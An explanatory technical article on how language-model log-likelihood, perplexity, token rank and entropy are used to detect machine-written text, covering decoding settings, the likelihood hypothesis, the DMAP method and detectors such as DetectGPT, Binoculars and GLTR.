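# Log-likelihood and perplexity as signals of machine-written text

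## How a language model assigns a probability to a text

Log-likelihood and perplexity both measure how probable a text is according to a language model, a program that predicts text. Engineers use them to compare models, and consider a model better if it gives higher probability to text outside its training data. Detectors of machine-written text instead use a fixed model to score different texts, because text from a model often has lower perplexity than text from a person. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) surveyed detectors that need no training on labelled examples and found that the most common one compared a passage's average log-probability with a threshold.

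### From tokens to a text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and those probabilities sum to 1. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

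To write, a program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Scoring an existing text involves no picking. The program feeds the text in and looks up, at each position, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The chain rule of probability then turns these numbers into the probability of the whole text:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

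Each factor is at most 1, so the product shrinks as the text grows, and for a page of prose it is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. Software therefore adds logarithms. The sum of the log-probabilities is the log-likelihood of the text, but it has the same defect as the product: a long text almost always comes out less probable than a short one, whoever wrote it. Dividing by the number of tokens removes most of that dependence on length, and "log-likelihood" in detection work usually means this average:

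$$\text{LL}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, with the sign reversed:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp(-\text{LL})=P(w_1,\dots,w_n)^{-1/n}$$

Suppose a text begins "She opened the" and continues "door and saw a heron". Each of the five new words is a single token, and a model gives them the invented probabilities below. The logarithms are natural.

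| Token | Probability | Logarithm | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| door | 0.5 | −0.69 | 8% |
| and | 0.25 | −1.39 | 16% |
| saw | 0.1 | −2.30 | 27% |
| a | 0.8 | −0.22 | 3% |
| heron | 0.02 | −3.91 | 46% |

The probabilities multiply to 0.0002. Their logarithms add up to −8.52, the average per token is about −1.70, and the perplexity is about 5.5. This can be read to mean that, on average, the model predicted each token as well as if it had been choosing among five and a half equally likely options.

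Nearly half of the total comes from the word "heron". If "man", with a probability of 0.2, replaced it, the perplexity of the five tokens would fall to about 3.5. In a text of 500 tokens, the same swap would change the average log-likelihood by less than 0.005. Perplexity is therefore unreliable when computed on only a sentence or two, because a single unexpected noun can strongly affect it.

### Rank and entropy

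A token with probability 0.1 may be an unlikely choice or the most likely one, depending on how the model distributes the remaining 0.9. If another token has all of it, the writer passed over a much more likely word. If it is spread over hundreds of tokens, 0.1 may be the highest probability any token has. *DMAP* (Kempton, Rozanova and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the central difficulty in interpreting token probabilities. Two further quantities help with it.

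Token rank is the position of the actual token when all candidates are ordered from most to least probable. After "So long and thanks for", the word "all" has rank 1 and "that" has rank 4. Rank does not show how much the probabilities differ, so "the" has rank 2 whether it is slightly or much less probable than "all".

Entropy describes the whole distribution, and it is the same whichever token the writer chose:

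$$H=-\sum_{v}p(v)\log p(v)$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. $-\log p(v)$ is the surprise of token $v$, and entropy is the average surprise when tokens occur as often as the model predicts. In the four-word example, the surprises are 0.82, 1.11, 1.90 and 2.53. Weighting each by its probability and adding the results gives an entropy of about 1.21. Four equally likely words would give 1.39, the maximum for four options. A distribution with 0.95 on one word and 0.05 on another gives 0.20.

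The entropy at a position is the expected surprise of a token there, so comparing a token's surprise with it shows whether the token was an unusual choice. "That" was unusual, with a surprise of 2.53 against an expected 1.21. "The", at 1.11, was about as surprising as expected.

### How a model's output departs from its probabilities

The simplest way to pick tokens is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token every time. It produces repetitive text, and the same prompt always leads to the same output. Pure sampling instead draws each token from the full distribution, so "that" follows "thanks for" in 8 cases out of 100. Jurafsky and Martin point out that pure sampling produces strange sentences because, although each rare token is improbable, a real vocabulary holds so many of them that together they come up often.

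Most systems therefore tilt the distribution towards its top before drawing. There are three common settings.

- *Temperature* raises every probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. With $\tau=0.5$, "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 and "that" drops from 0.08 to 0.02. With $\tau=0.1$, "all" takes 0.95 and the output is close to greedy. Values above 1 flatten the distribution instead.
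- *Top-k* keeps the $k$ most probable tokens and discards the rest. With $k=2$, only "all" and "the" survive, at 0.57 and 0.43.
- *Top-p*, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability exceeds $p$. With $p=0.8$, the set is "all", "the" and "your", which together hold 0.92. Where the model is nearly certain the set may shrink to one token, and where many continuations are plausible it may run to hundreds.

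These settings affect detection because each of them can remove improbable tokens that pure sampling would have allowed. They are also easy to get wrong. Kempton and colleagues give every token of a text a position between 0 and 1, based on how much probability the model gave to the tokens ranked above it. If the text came from a model by pure sampling, and the same model does the measuring, the positions spread evenly. If a cut-off was applied, fewer of them fall near 1. Kempton and colleagues used this check to find an error in the data behind most of the leading papers on zero-shot detection, including *DetectGPT*. The papers reported pure sampling, but the Hugging Face software library had applied top-k with $k=50$ by default, and the researchers had not noticed.

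Training matters as well as decoding. A base model has had only pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token of a vast body of text, much of it from the web. Jurafsky and Martin describe two stages that usually follow. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good responses. In preference alignment, it trains on pairs of responses, one accepted and one rejected, until it favours the accepted kind. The term "instruction-tuned model" is usually used loosely for a model that has been through both. Such a model still outputs a probability for every token, but those probabilities now reflect the responses its trainers wanted rather than ordinary written text. Chatbots are instruction-tuned models, so nearly all the machine text that a teacher or an editor sees comes from one, but much of the research on detection used base models.

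### One text, many perplexities

The perplexity of a text depends on the model used to score it as well as on the text itself. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) trained three very simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and used each to score the same further 1.5 million words from the newspaper. The model that used only the frequency of single words gave a perplexity of 962. The model that also used the preceding word gave 170, and the one that used the preceding two words gave 109.

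Perplexity also depends on the tokeniser, the component that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models assign the same total log-likelihood, −60, to a paragraph. If one tokeniser cuts the paragraph into 20 tokens and the other into 25, the perplexities are about 20 and 11.

Averaging log-likelihood over words or bytes instead of tokens does not make scores fully independent of the tokeniser. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends this averaging, and its software reports bits per byte, the number of bits needed to encode each byte of text, as a tokeniser-independent measure. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) tested the idea on untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Such models have learned nothing, so a neutral measure should score them all alike. Per-token perplexity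 does not, since it equals the size of the vocabulary. Bits per byte also varies, because a larger vocabulary needs fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the score was best at a vocabulary of around 24,000. Untrained models using two published tokenisers, each with a vocabulary of 200,000, differed by 0.88 bits per byte.

Tokenisation also causes a smaller loss of probability. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) notes that the same sentence corresponds to several token sequences, and that a model spreads probability over all of them while the tokeniser produces only one. The score leaves out the probability of the others, and adding it back is not feasible. For these reasons, a detection threshold tuned on one scoring model's perplexities is not valid for another's.

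The probability a model assigns to a token also depends on how much text comes before it. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* demonstrates this with GPT-2 large, a 2019 model that can take in at most 1,024 tokens at a time. Cutting the WikiText-2 test set into separate blocks of that length gives a perplexity of 19.44, because the tokens at the start of each block have almost nothing before them. Letting the blocks overlap, so that nearly every token has at least 512 others before it, lowers the perplexity to 16.44 for the same model and text.

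A detector normally doesn't have the prompt. If the prompt asked for a story about a heron, the word "heron" was likely for the model that wrote the story, but a detector that reads only the story will give the word's first appearance a low probability. The size of this effect depends on the text's length. Kempton and colleagues compared their histograms with and without the prompt, using text from Mistral 7B, Falcon and Llama 3.1 8B. Leaving out the prompt added only a little noise at 300 tokens. The effect was larger in further runs on 50-token texts, as one would expect when the prompt is a large share of the prompt and text combined.

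### The model that writes and the model that scores

Detection can involve two models. The generating model produced the text, if the text is machine-written, and the scoring model supplies the probabilities that the detector uses. The cleanest experiments use the same model for both, but in practice a detector often has to rely on a surrogate, a scoring model that stands in for an unknown or closed generator.

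White-box access means being able to obtain the generating model's own probabilities for a given text. Under Mitchell and colleagues' definition, it requires neither the model's parameters nor its architecture. A company could keep its model on its own servers and still grant white-box access if it returned a log-probability for each token of a text the user submitted, though many companies do not. Some authors take the phrase to mean access to the model's inner workings. Guo and Yu (2023), in *AuthentiGPT*, object that DetectGPT needs the model's parameters.

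"Black-box" is the more ambiguous of the two terms. Guo and Yu use it for a model that the user can only send prompts to and receive text from, which is better called text-only access. Kempton and colleagues use it for scoring a text with a different model from the one that wrote it. A detector still gets a full set of probabilities in Kempton and colleagues' sense, but may have none in Guo and Yu's.

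### How researchers grade a detector

A detector gives each text a score and compares it with a threshold to reach a verdict. Someone must choose that threshold using texts of known origin, even for a zero-shot detector, which needs no training on labelled texts. Researchers often postpone the choice by reporting AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of machine texts caught against the share of human texts wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area is the chance that a random machine text scores as more machine-like than a random human text. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

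An AUROC below 0.5 means that a detector usually rates human text as more machine-like than machine text. Kempton and colleagues found this with Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that compares each token's probability with those of the alternatives at the same position. On news text generated by the base model Llama 3.1 8B and scored by a different model, its AUROC was 0.70 under top-k sampling and 0.20 under pure sampling. Reversing the detector's verdicts would raise the second figure to 0.80 but lower the first to 0.30, and a user checking a paragraph of unknown origin does not know which sampling method produced it.

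AUROC also hides the errors that matter most. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a detector labels machine-written, and recall is the share of machine-written texts that it catches. Suppose a detector scores 100 human texts and 100 machine texts. Ten of the human texts, perhaps contracts full of stock phrases, score as more machine-like than every machine text, and the other ninety score as less machine-like than all of them. The AUROC is a respectable 0.90. But a threshold that flags at most one human text has to be higher than the scores of nearly all those contracts, so it catches no machine text, and recall at a 1% false-positive rate is zero.

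Suppose a second detector scores half of the machine texts above every human text and does no better than guessing on the other half. Its AUROC is only 0.75, but it detects about half of the machine texts at the same 1% limit, so it is much better than the first detector for deciding whether to accuse a student.

For this reason, *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, uses recall at a 1% false-positive rate as its main metric. It warns that a detector can have a decent AUROC even when its recall at that limit is close to zero. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) proposes a compromise, a weighted AUROC whose weight has fallen by half at a false-positive rate of 5%. Even the 1% limit is not especially strict. *AEyeDE* (2026) points out that it means falsely labelling one human-written text in a hundred. At that rate, a university that checked 20,000 human-written essays would wrongly flag about 200.

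## Why generated text is often more probable than human text

The likelihood hypothesis is the claim that machine-written text is more probable under a scoring model than human-written text is. Kempton, Drobnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Log-Likelihood, Simpson’s Paradox, and the Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, describe it as the basis of the dominant approach to detection. The hypothesis is not true by definition, because either kind of text can be more probable on average. Models tend to choose tokens to which they give high probability, but a model that samples from its full distribution also chooses improbable tokens, as often as their probabilities dictate. People also write many predictable words.

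### The expected gap

Treat human writing as a random source $h$ that produces each possible text with some probability. Let $m$ be the distribution that generated text actually follows, with any temperature or cut-off included, and let $s$ be the scoring model. The average log-likelihood of human text under $s$ then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{h}[\log s]=-\big[H(h)+\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,s)\big]$$

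$H(h)$ is the entropy of human writing, the surprise that would remain even for a predictor that knew $h$ exactly. $\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,s)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra surprise that comes from predicting with $s$ when the text comes from $h$. It is never negative, and it is zero only if $s$ matches $h$. Generated text splits in the same way, so the expected gap in log-likelihood, machine minus human, is

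$$\text{gap}=\big[H(h)+\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,s)\big]-\big[H(m)+\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,s)\big]$$

Under the likelihood hypothesis, this number is positive. It increases when human writing is more varied or the scoring model predicts it worse, and decreases when machine writing is more varied or the generating model differs more from the scoring model. All four terms are averages per token, taken over human-written contexts for the human terms and machine-written contexts for the machine terms. If a model drifts into nonsense halfway through a text, its uncertainty about how to continue the nonsense therefore counts towards $H(m)$.

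The case most favourable to a detector would seem to be the one where it has the generating model itself and the text is a pure sample. Then $m=s$, the last divergence vanishes, and the gap becomes

$$\text{gap}=H(h)+\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,s)-H(s)$$

The first two terms add up to the model's log loss on human text, which pretraining is designed to reduce. The gap is therefore positive only if this loss is greater than the entropy of the model's own text, which the formula doesn't guarantee. A perfect model of human writing would have $s=h$ and a gap of zero. An imperfect model has a positive $\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,s)$, which increases the gap, but the gap can still be negative because the model's entropy may exceed that of human writing by more than the divergence.

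### An example with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the scoring model always gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table compares two ways of sampling from this model with two invented human sources. "Divergence" is the extra surprise from predicting the source with the scoring model instead of the source's own probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of entropy plus divergence.

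| Source of the text | Probabilities | Entropy | Divergence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, pure sampling | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 | 2.45 |
| Model, temperature 0.5 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 1.98 |
| First human source | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.03 | 0.05 | 2.94 |
| Second human source | 0.7, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 2.17 |

The first human source uses the rare third token twice as often as the model predicts, and its text has a higher perplexity than a pure sample, consistent with the likelihood hypothesis. The second human source uses the rare token half as often as the model predicts, and its text has a lower perplexity than the machine text, 2.17 against 2.45. For this second source, a detector that flags low perplexity would rate the human text as more likely to be machine-written than the machine text.

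Lowering the temperature to 0.5 gives the machine text a lower cross-entropy than both human sources. The sampling distribution no longer matches the scoring model, so the divergence rises from 0 to 0.09, but the entropy falls by more, 0.30.

### Base models under pure sampling

Real base models often give results like those for the second human source. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared several models' perplexity on human text with the entropy of their own long generations, expressed on the same scale. GPT-2 scored 23.7 on human web text and 61.2 on its own output. The gap is about −0.95, so GPT-2's long pure samples were much less probable under GPT-2 than human writing was. The other three models showed the same pattern, and the smallest difference was 28.1 on human text against 34.7 on the model's own output.

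Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the measurement on 19 base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families, with up to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 tokens of human-written context from a Wikipedia article, a story or a programming solution, and let it continue for up to 1,024 tokens. Their "calibration error" is the entropy of the generations minus the log loss on human text, which is the gap for $m=s$ with its sign reversed. Entropy was higher than log loss, and the difference grew as the text went on because the entropy of the generated text rose while the loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly.

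Cao and colleagues attribute the rise to accumulating errors. In training, a model predicts each token from human text, but in generation it predicts from its own earlier output. Pure sampling eventually produces an odd token. Because the training data contained little text following such tokens, the model's next distribution is flatter, which makes another odd token more likely. In theory, even a model that predicts each token very accurately can drift a long way.

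Larger models drifted less on prose, but the improvement was very slow. Cao and colleagues suggest that this is because language has a long tail of rare items, so more training data keeps adding new items that appear only once. In their simplified version of the problem, the chance of producing such an item hardly falls with more data when word frequencies have the heavy tail typical of prose. It falls faster for computer code, whose tail is lighter, and measurements on real models showed a similar contrast. If the error shrinks with an exponent of −0.10, close to the values they found for prose, reducing it tenfold takes ten billion times as much data.

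Cao and colleagues print excerpts from Qwen2.5-14B that show how a likelihood detector can misjudge generated text. The excerpt with the highest entropy, 7.6 per token, is a jumble of broken web code and stray symbols. A reader would suspect a machine, but a detector that looks for low perplexity would treat it as very human. One of the excerpts with the lowest entropy, 0.07, is a fluent encyclopedia entry about an episode of *The Office*. Cao and colleagues describe text of this kind as either repetitive or copied from training data.

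Entropy and log loss are close near the start of a generation, so the gap for a short pure sample may be small, whether positive or negative. In long texts, the gap becomes clearly negative.

### How decoding settings make the gap positive

For a given context, top-k and top-p can only raise the expected log-likelihood of the next token under the model, because every token they remove is no more probable than any token they keep. Temperatures below 1 have the same effect more gradually. All three methods also make the drift described above less likely, because they rarely select the unlikely token that would start it.

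In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) measured the size of the effect. They took 2,000 human texts from 11 domains and had the base model Llama-3.2-3B write a counterpart to each under 37 decoding configurations. The human texts had a perplexity of 14.3 and the pure samples 38.1, contrary to the hypothesis that machine text is more probable than human text. At a temperature of 0.9, the machine text had a perplexity of 11.1, which is lower than the human texts' and fits the hypothesis.

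The table lists perplexity alongside the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT and of Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two models. Both detectors used Llama-3.2-3B and its instruction-tuned version, one of which had generated the text.

| Decoding of Llama-3.2-3B | Perplexity (human: 14.3) | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
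| Top-p 0.9 | 10.4 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Top-k 50 | 16.0 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Top-k 1,000 | 73.7 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612.5 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

At a temperature of 1.1, Binoculars separated human and generated text almost perfectly, but with the labels reversed. Few people would use temperatures above 1 because they produce poor text, but a repetition penalty, a milder change that lowers the probability of tokens already in the text, had a similar effect. At 1.05, the weakest penalty tested, perplexity rose to 107.6 and the AUROC of Binoculars fell to 0.07.

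The perplexities in this table are averages, and their erratic pattern suggests that a few very strange texts raise them. Keeping 50 candidates gave 16.0, but keeping 75 gave 9.6, although a looser cut-off should let in more improbable tokens. With 1,000 candidates the average was five times the human one, yet both detectors still had AUROCs above 0.5. This is partly because the detectors use more than perplexity. It may also be because a few degenerate outputs can change a mean a lot, while AUROC depends only on how often a machine text outscores a human one. A negative expected gap therefore does not prove that a detector's AUROC is below 0.5.

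### How instruction tuning makes the gap positive

Most chatbot text looks probable even without a low temperature, because instruction tuning tends to make a model overconfident, putting more probability on its preferred tokens than their accuracy warrants. Cao and colleagues compared tuned models with their base models and found that tuning lowered the entropy of the output and raised the log loss on human text. With $m=s$, each change widens the gap. In the largest tuned models the entropy fell below the log loss, so even a pure sample would be more probable than human text. Tuning apparently moved Llama 3 the other way, but Cao and colleagues suspect a fault in how the software configured its tokeniser.

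A detector seldom has access to the tuned model, so it usually has to rely on the text also looking probable to a different model. Text from GPT-5.4, a 2026 model from OpenAI, looks only slightly more probable than human text when scored this way. In their study of Simpson's paradox, Kempton and colleagues used OPT-125m, a small base model that Meta released in 2022, and found an average log-likelihood per token of −3.05 for GPT-5.4 and −3.22 for people, or perplexities of about 21 and 25. The same kind of signal was much stronger for text from older chatbots, and Kempton and colleagues attribute the decline to developers having reduced overconfidence.

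The difference is small on average, but it varies by context. The same researchers sorted tokens into 50 groups with similar preceding text, as measured by OPT-125m's internal representations. In the largest group, GPT-5.4's tokens had an average log-likelihood of −1.18 and human tokens −1.78, a strong signal in the expected direction. In another of the ten largest groups, the averages were −4.65 and −4.13, so the human tokens were more probable. The averages differed more between groups than between GPT-5.4 and human writers. The likelihood hypothesis can therefore hold for a whole collection of texts but fail for many of the contexts within it.

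#### Probability and judged quality

Preference alignment might also raise probability for a different reason, if people simply prefer probable text. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, studied this link. They start from a standard description of alignment, in which the ideal aligned model $p_+$ reweights the base model $p$ by a reward $r$, a score that stands in for human judgement:

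$$p_+(y)\propto p(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $y$ is a whole response, and a smaller $\beta$ gives the reward more weight. If probable responses also tend to earn high rewards, the reweighting moves the model's output towards responses that were already probable under the base model. The gap between generated and human text then widens when a detector scores both with the base model.

Tan and colleagues sampled answers to 1,000 prompts from an aligned version of Llama 2 7B and found that answers with higher reward tended to have higher log-probability under the base model (rank correlation 0.38). When they compared whole collections of answers, produced with different decoding methods and temperatures, collections with higher average reward tended to have lower average log-probability (correlation −0.93).

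The logarithm of the formula explains the reversal. Up to a constant, $\log p_+$ equals $\log p+r/\beta$. Large samples from the aligned model nearly all have about the same average $\log p_+$, so a sample with a higher average $\log p$ must have a lower average reward. In the experiment, higher temperatures produced samples that were less probable and better rewarded. A developer who chose decoding settings by reward alone could therefore produce text that is harder to catch with likelihood detectors.

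Two things limit how far this result applies to detection. It measures "quality" with a reward model trained on judgements of helpfulness, and it uses the probabilities of whole responses, whereas detectors use the average log-likelihood per token.

### DMAP: where a text's tokens fall in the distribution

An average log-likelihood cannot show whether a text is improbable because it contains a few very rare tokens or because it keeps passing over the likeliest one. DMAP, the method that Kempton and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, keeps that information. It works on one token at a time:

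1. The scoring model gives a probability to every candidate for the next position, and DMAP sorts the candidates from most to least probable.
2. It lays them end to end along the line from 0 to 1, each taking up a length equal to its probability. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first token occupies the interval from 0 to 0.6, the second from 0.6 to 0.9 and the third from 0.9 to 1.
3. It finds the interval of the token that the text actually contains and draws a point at random from inside it.

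Repeating this for every token gives a set of points, and a histogram of them shows where in the distribution the text's tokens fall more or less often than the scoring model predicts.

Kempton and colleagues prove that a pure sample from the scoring model gives a histogram that is flat apart from noise. For a point to land in a given stretch of a token's interval, the token must be sampled, which has a probability equal to the interval's length, and the random draw must then hit the stretch, which has a probability equal to the stretch's share of the interval. The product of these probabilities is the length of the stretch. This is true whatever text came before, so each point is independent of the earlier ones. The result also holds for other decoding settings, provided that the scoring model's probabilities are adjusted in the same way before DMAP uses them.

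In the three-token example, the histogram is uneven when the sources differ. If the first human source wrote the text, the height would be 0.83 up to 0.6, 1 from there to 0.9, and 2 above 0.9. Kempton and colleagues call an excess at the improbable end "tail bias". At temperature 0.5, the heights would be about 1.30, 0.65 and 0.22, an excess at the probable end, or "head bias".

For most of their plots, they modify the method in two ways. They spread each token evenly over its interval instead of drawing a random point, which removes some noise. They also give more weight to positions with high entropy, up to a cap, because when the next token is almost certain under the model, the points are spread almost evenly regardless of who wrote the text.

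#### Histograms of base models, tuned models and people

When OPT-125m both generated and scored the text, pure sampling produced the nearly flat histogram that the theorem predicts. Top-p sampling at 0.8 produced a histogram that was flat up to 0.8 and then dropped steeply. Top-k sampling at 50 produced one that was flat for about the first half and then sloped down, because the 50 most probable tokens hold nearly all the probability at some positions and much less at others.

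Human news articles, again scored by OPT-125m, resembled both human sources from the example. People chose moderately improbable tokens more often than the model predicted, but chose tokens from the bottom 5% of its distribution less often. This shortage was much smaller when newer models scored the text. It matters for detection because tokens in the bottom 5% produce the most extreme log-likelihoods, and human text contains fewer of them than a pure sample from the model does.

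Pure samples from the base model Mistral 7B were tail-biased under OPT-125m, as were samples from Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and Llama 3.1 8B when these models scored one another's text. The gap formula explains part of this. When the generating and scoring models differ, $\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,s)$ is positive, and if the generating model's entropy is at least as high as the scoring model's, its text must be less probable than the scoring model's own samples. Whether it is also less probable than human text depends on the other half of the formula. Kempton and colleagues add that a result about log-likelihood does not strictly determine the shape of a histogram, though it suggests the same pattern.

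Text from Mistral 7B Instruct and from ChatGPT had a clear head bias. To find the cause of such a bias, Kempton and colleagues trained small Pythia base models separately on three sets of answers to the same questions, written by people, by Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, and by Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0.7. All three kinds of training reduced the original models' tail bias, but only the temperature 0.7 answers made the models head-biased. Developers often train on text that another model generated at a low temperature, so some of the overconfidence in chatbots may come from the decoding setting used to produce their training data. The experiment shows that training data can cause head bias, but it doesn't show how much of a commercial chatbot's bias arises this way, because it used models of at most a billion parameters and no preference alignment.

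### The dispute over pure samples

These histograms conflict with the results that made zero-shot detection popular. Mitchell and colleagues stated that they sampled from the "raw conditional distribution" of five base models: GPT-2, OPT-2.7B, GPT-Neo-2.7B, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. When the generating model also scored the text, average log-likelihood reached an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.97, depending on the model and the type of text. The AUROC for GPT-2 was 0.86 on news, 0.91 on encyclopedia passages and 0.97 on stories. Yet Braverman and colleagues had found that long GPT-2 samples were less probable than human text.

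Kempton and colleagues tested three detectors on text from newer base models, sampled with and without top-k. The models were given the first 30 tokens of human texts and wrote 150 more for each. DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT scored the text with GPT-Neo-2.7B, and Binoculars used a pair of Falcon 7B models. The AUROCs for news articles were as follows, first for $k=50$ and then for pure sampling.

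| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 0.606 / 0.408 | 0.679 / 0.486 | 0.635 / 0.445 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.702 / 0.200 | 0.770 / 0.276 | 0.765 / 0.289 |
| Binoculars | 0.825 / 0.325 | 0.823 / 0.350 | 0.857 / 0.416 |

They ran the same tests on encyclopedia passages and stories. Under pure sampling, all 27 combinations of detector, model and type of text scored below 0.5, and the highest score was 0.492. With $k=50$, 26 of the 27 scored above 0.5.

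They attribute the earlier success to a default top-k setting that went unnoticed when *DetectGPT* and several later papers generated supposedly pure samples. A statistical test of how far a histogram is from flat can expose such errors. In one demonstration, about 10,000 tokens from Llama 3.1 8B were enough to rule out pure sampling from Mistral 7B, which would have produced so uneven a histogram with a probability below one in ten billion. *DetectGPT* had reported that top-k and top-p sampling raise log-likelihood and make detection easier, so a hidden top-k setting would have inflated its results.

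The new tests settle part of the conflict. They switched top-k on and off but kept the generating models, prompts and detectors the same, so the cut-off must have made those detectors work on those models. The published results for older base models are therefore no longer evidence that likelihood detectors can recognise text sampled without a cut-off.

But the new tests differ from the old ones in how they score text. Mitchell and colleagues scored each text with the model that wrote it, whereas Kempton and colleagues used surrogate models, which adds the $\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,s)$ term and lowers the gap. When the generating model does the scoring, *DMAP* reports histograms but no AUROC, and concludes only that the signal is "much weaker than previously reported". That wording is consistent with a small positive gap on short passages, where errors have had little time to accumulate. Regenerating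 the GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX texts without top-k, and scoring each with the model that wrote it, would show how much of the original result holds.

Few people see pure samples from a base model in ordinary use, but someone who wants to evade a detector can run a base model and prompt it carefully. Kempton and colleagues recommend that researchers test detectors separately on base models and instruction-tuned models, since success on one kind is weak evidence of success on the other.

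## Detectors built on each token's probability, rank or entropy

The simplest detector applies the likelihood hypothesis directly. It splits the text into tokens, averages the log-probabilities that the scoring model assigns to them, and labels the text machine-written if the average is above a threshold.

The threshold comes from texts of known origin. *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020), a survey, describes a rule that OpenAI used for GPT-2. A text counts as machine-written if its likelihood is closer to the mean for machine texts than to the mean for human texts, so the threshold is halfway between the two means. Under OPT-125m, the mean was −3.05 for GPT-5.4 and −3.22 for human writers, so the threshold would be about −3.14, or a perplexity of 23.

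A halfway threshold does not limit false accusations, and if the two groups overlap heavily, it may label nearly half of the human texts as machine-written. Someone who can accept a false-positive rate of only 1% should instead score a large collection of human texts and set the threshold so that just 1% of them exceed it. This requires no machine text, but the 1% rate holds only for writing that resembles the collection.

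### GLTR and OpenAI's test on GPT-2

Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) presented *GLTR* (Giant Language model Test Room), a tool that colours each word by its rank under a scoring model, such as the smallest GPT-2, and leaves a human reader to judge whether the text is machine-written. Words in the top 10 are green, the rest of the top 100 yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 red, and all others purple. They reasoned that a system has to favour its most probable words to write fluently, so its text should be mostly green and yellow, with few of the red and purple words found in human text.

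This assumption was safe for the GPT-2 samples they tested, which were generated at a temperature of 0.7 or by top-k sampling with $k=40$. Human writers used words outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as the machine texts did.

To test whether the colours help, Gehrmann and colleagues gave 35 students five texts without them and then, after a short tutorial, five texts with them. Accuracy rose from 54% to 72%. Three of the five texts in each round were machine-written, so a student who called everything fake would have scored 60%. The coloured texts always came second, so practice and the tutorial may explain some of the improvement.

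OpenAI tried the automatic approach in the same year and described it in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Its researchers set a threshold on total log-probability, although later papers usually describe the method as using the average. Totals are comparable only between texts of similar length. On GPT-2 text sampled with $k=40$, the method was 83–85% accurate, worse than OpenAI's baseline classifier based on word counts.

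### Rank, log-rank and their ratio to likelihood

If $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token and $r_i$ its rank, the rank-based scores are

$$\text{average rank}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i,\qquad \text{average log-rank}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log r_i$$

Low values of either suggest a machine. Unlike log-likelihood, they treat an improbable token as machine-like if it was still the model's first choice.

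The logarithm matters because ranks run into the tens of thousands. Suppose the last five words of the earlier example, "She opened the door and saw a heron", have ranks 1, 2, 3, 1 and 12. Now suppose "theodolite", treated as a single token with probability 0.00001 and rank 6,000, replaces "heron".

| Last word | Average log-likelihood | Average rank | Average log-rank | LRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
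| heron | −1.70 | 3.8 | 0.86 | 1.99 |
| theodolite | −3.22 | 1,201 | 2.10 | 1.54 |

With "theodolite", the average rank depends almost entirely on that one word. The average log-rank also rises, but the other four words still affect it.

The last column is the log-likelihood log-rank ratio, which Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *DetectLLM*, introduced:

$$\text{LRR}=-\frac{\sum_i\log p_i}{\sum_i\log r_i}$$

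A high LRR suggests a machine. The ratio is high when tokens have low probabilities but still rank near the top of the list, as happens when a writer keeps choosing the most likely tokens in contexts where many are plausible. Two texts with the same average log-likelihood of −2 but average log-ranks of 0.8 and 1.2 have LRRs of 2.5 and 1.67, so LRR can separate them where likelihood cannot. Su and colleagues tentatively suggest that machine text has the higher ratio because its log-rank stands out more than its log-likelihood does. The ratio is undefined if every token has rank 1, as in greedy output scored by the model that wrote it, because the denominator is then zero.

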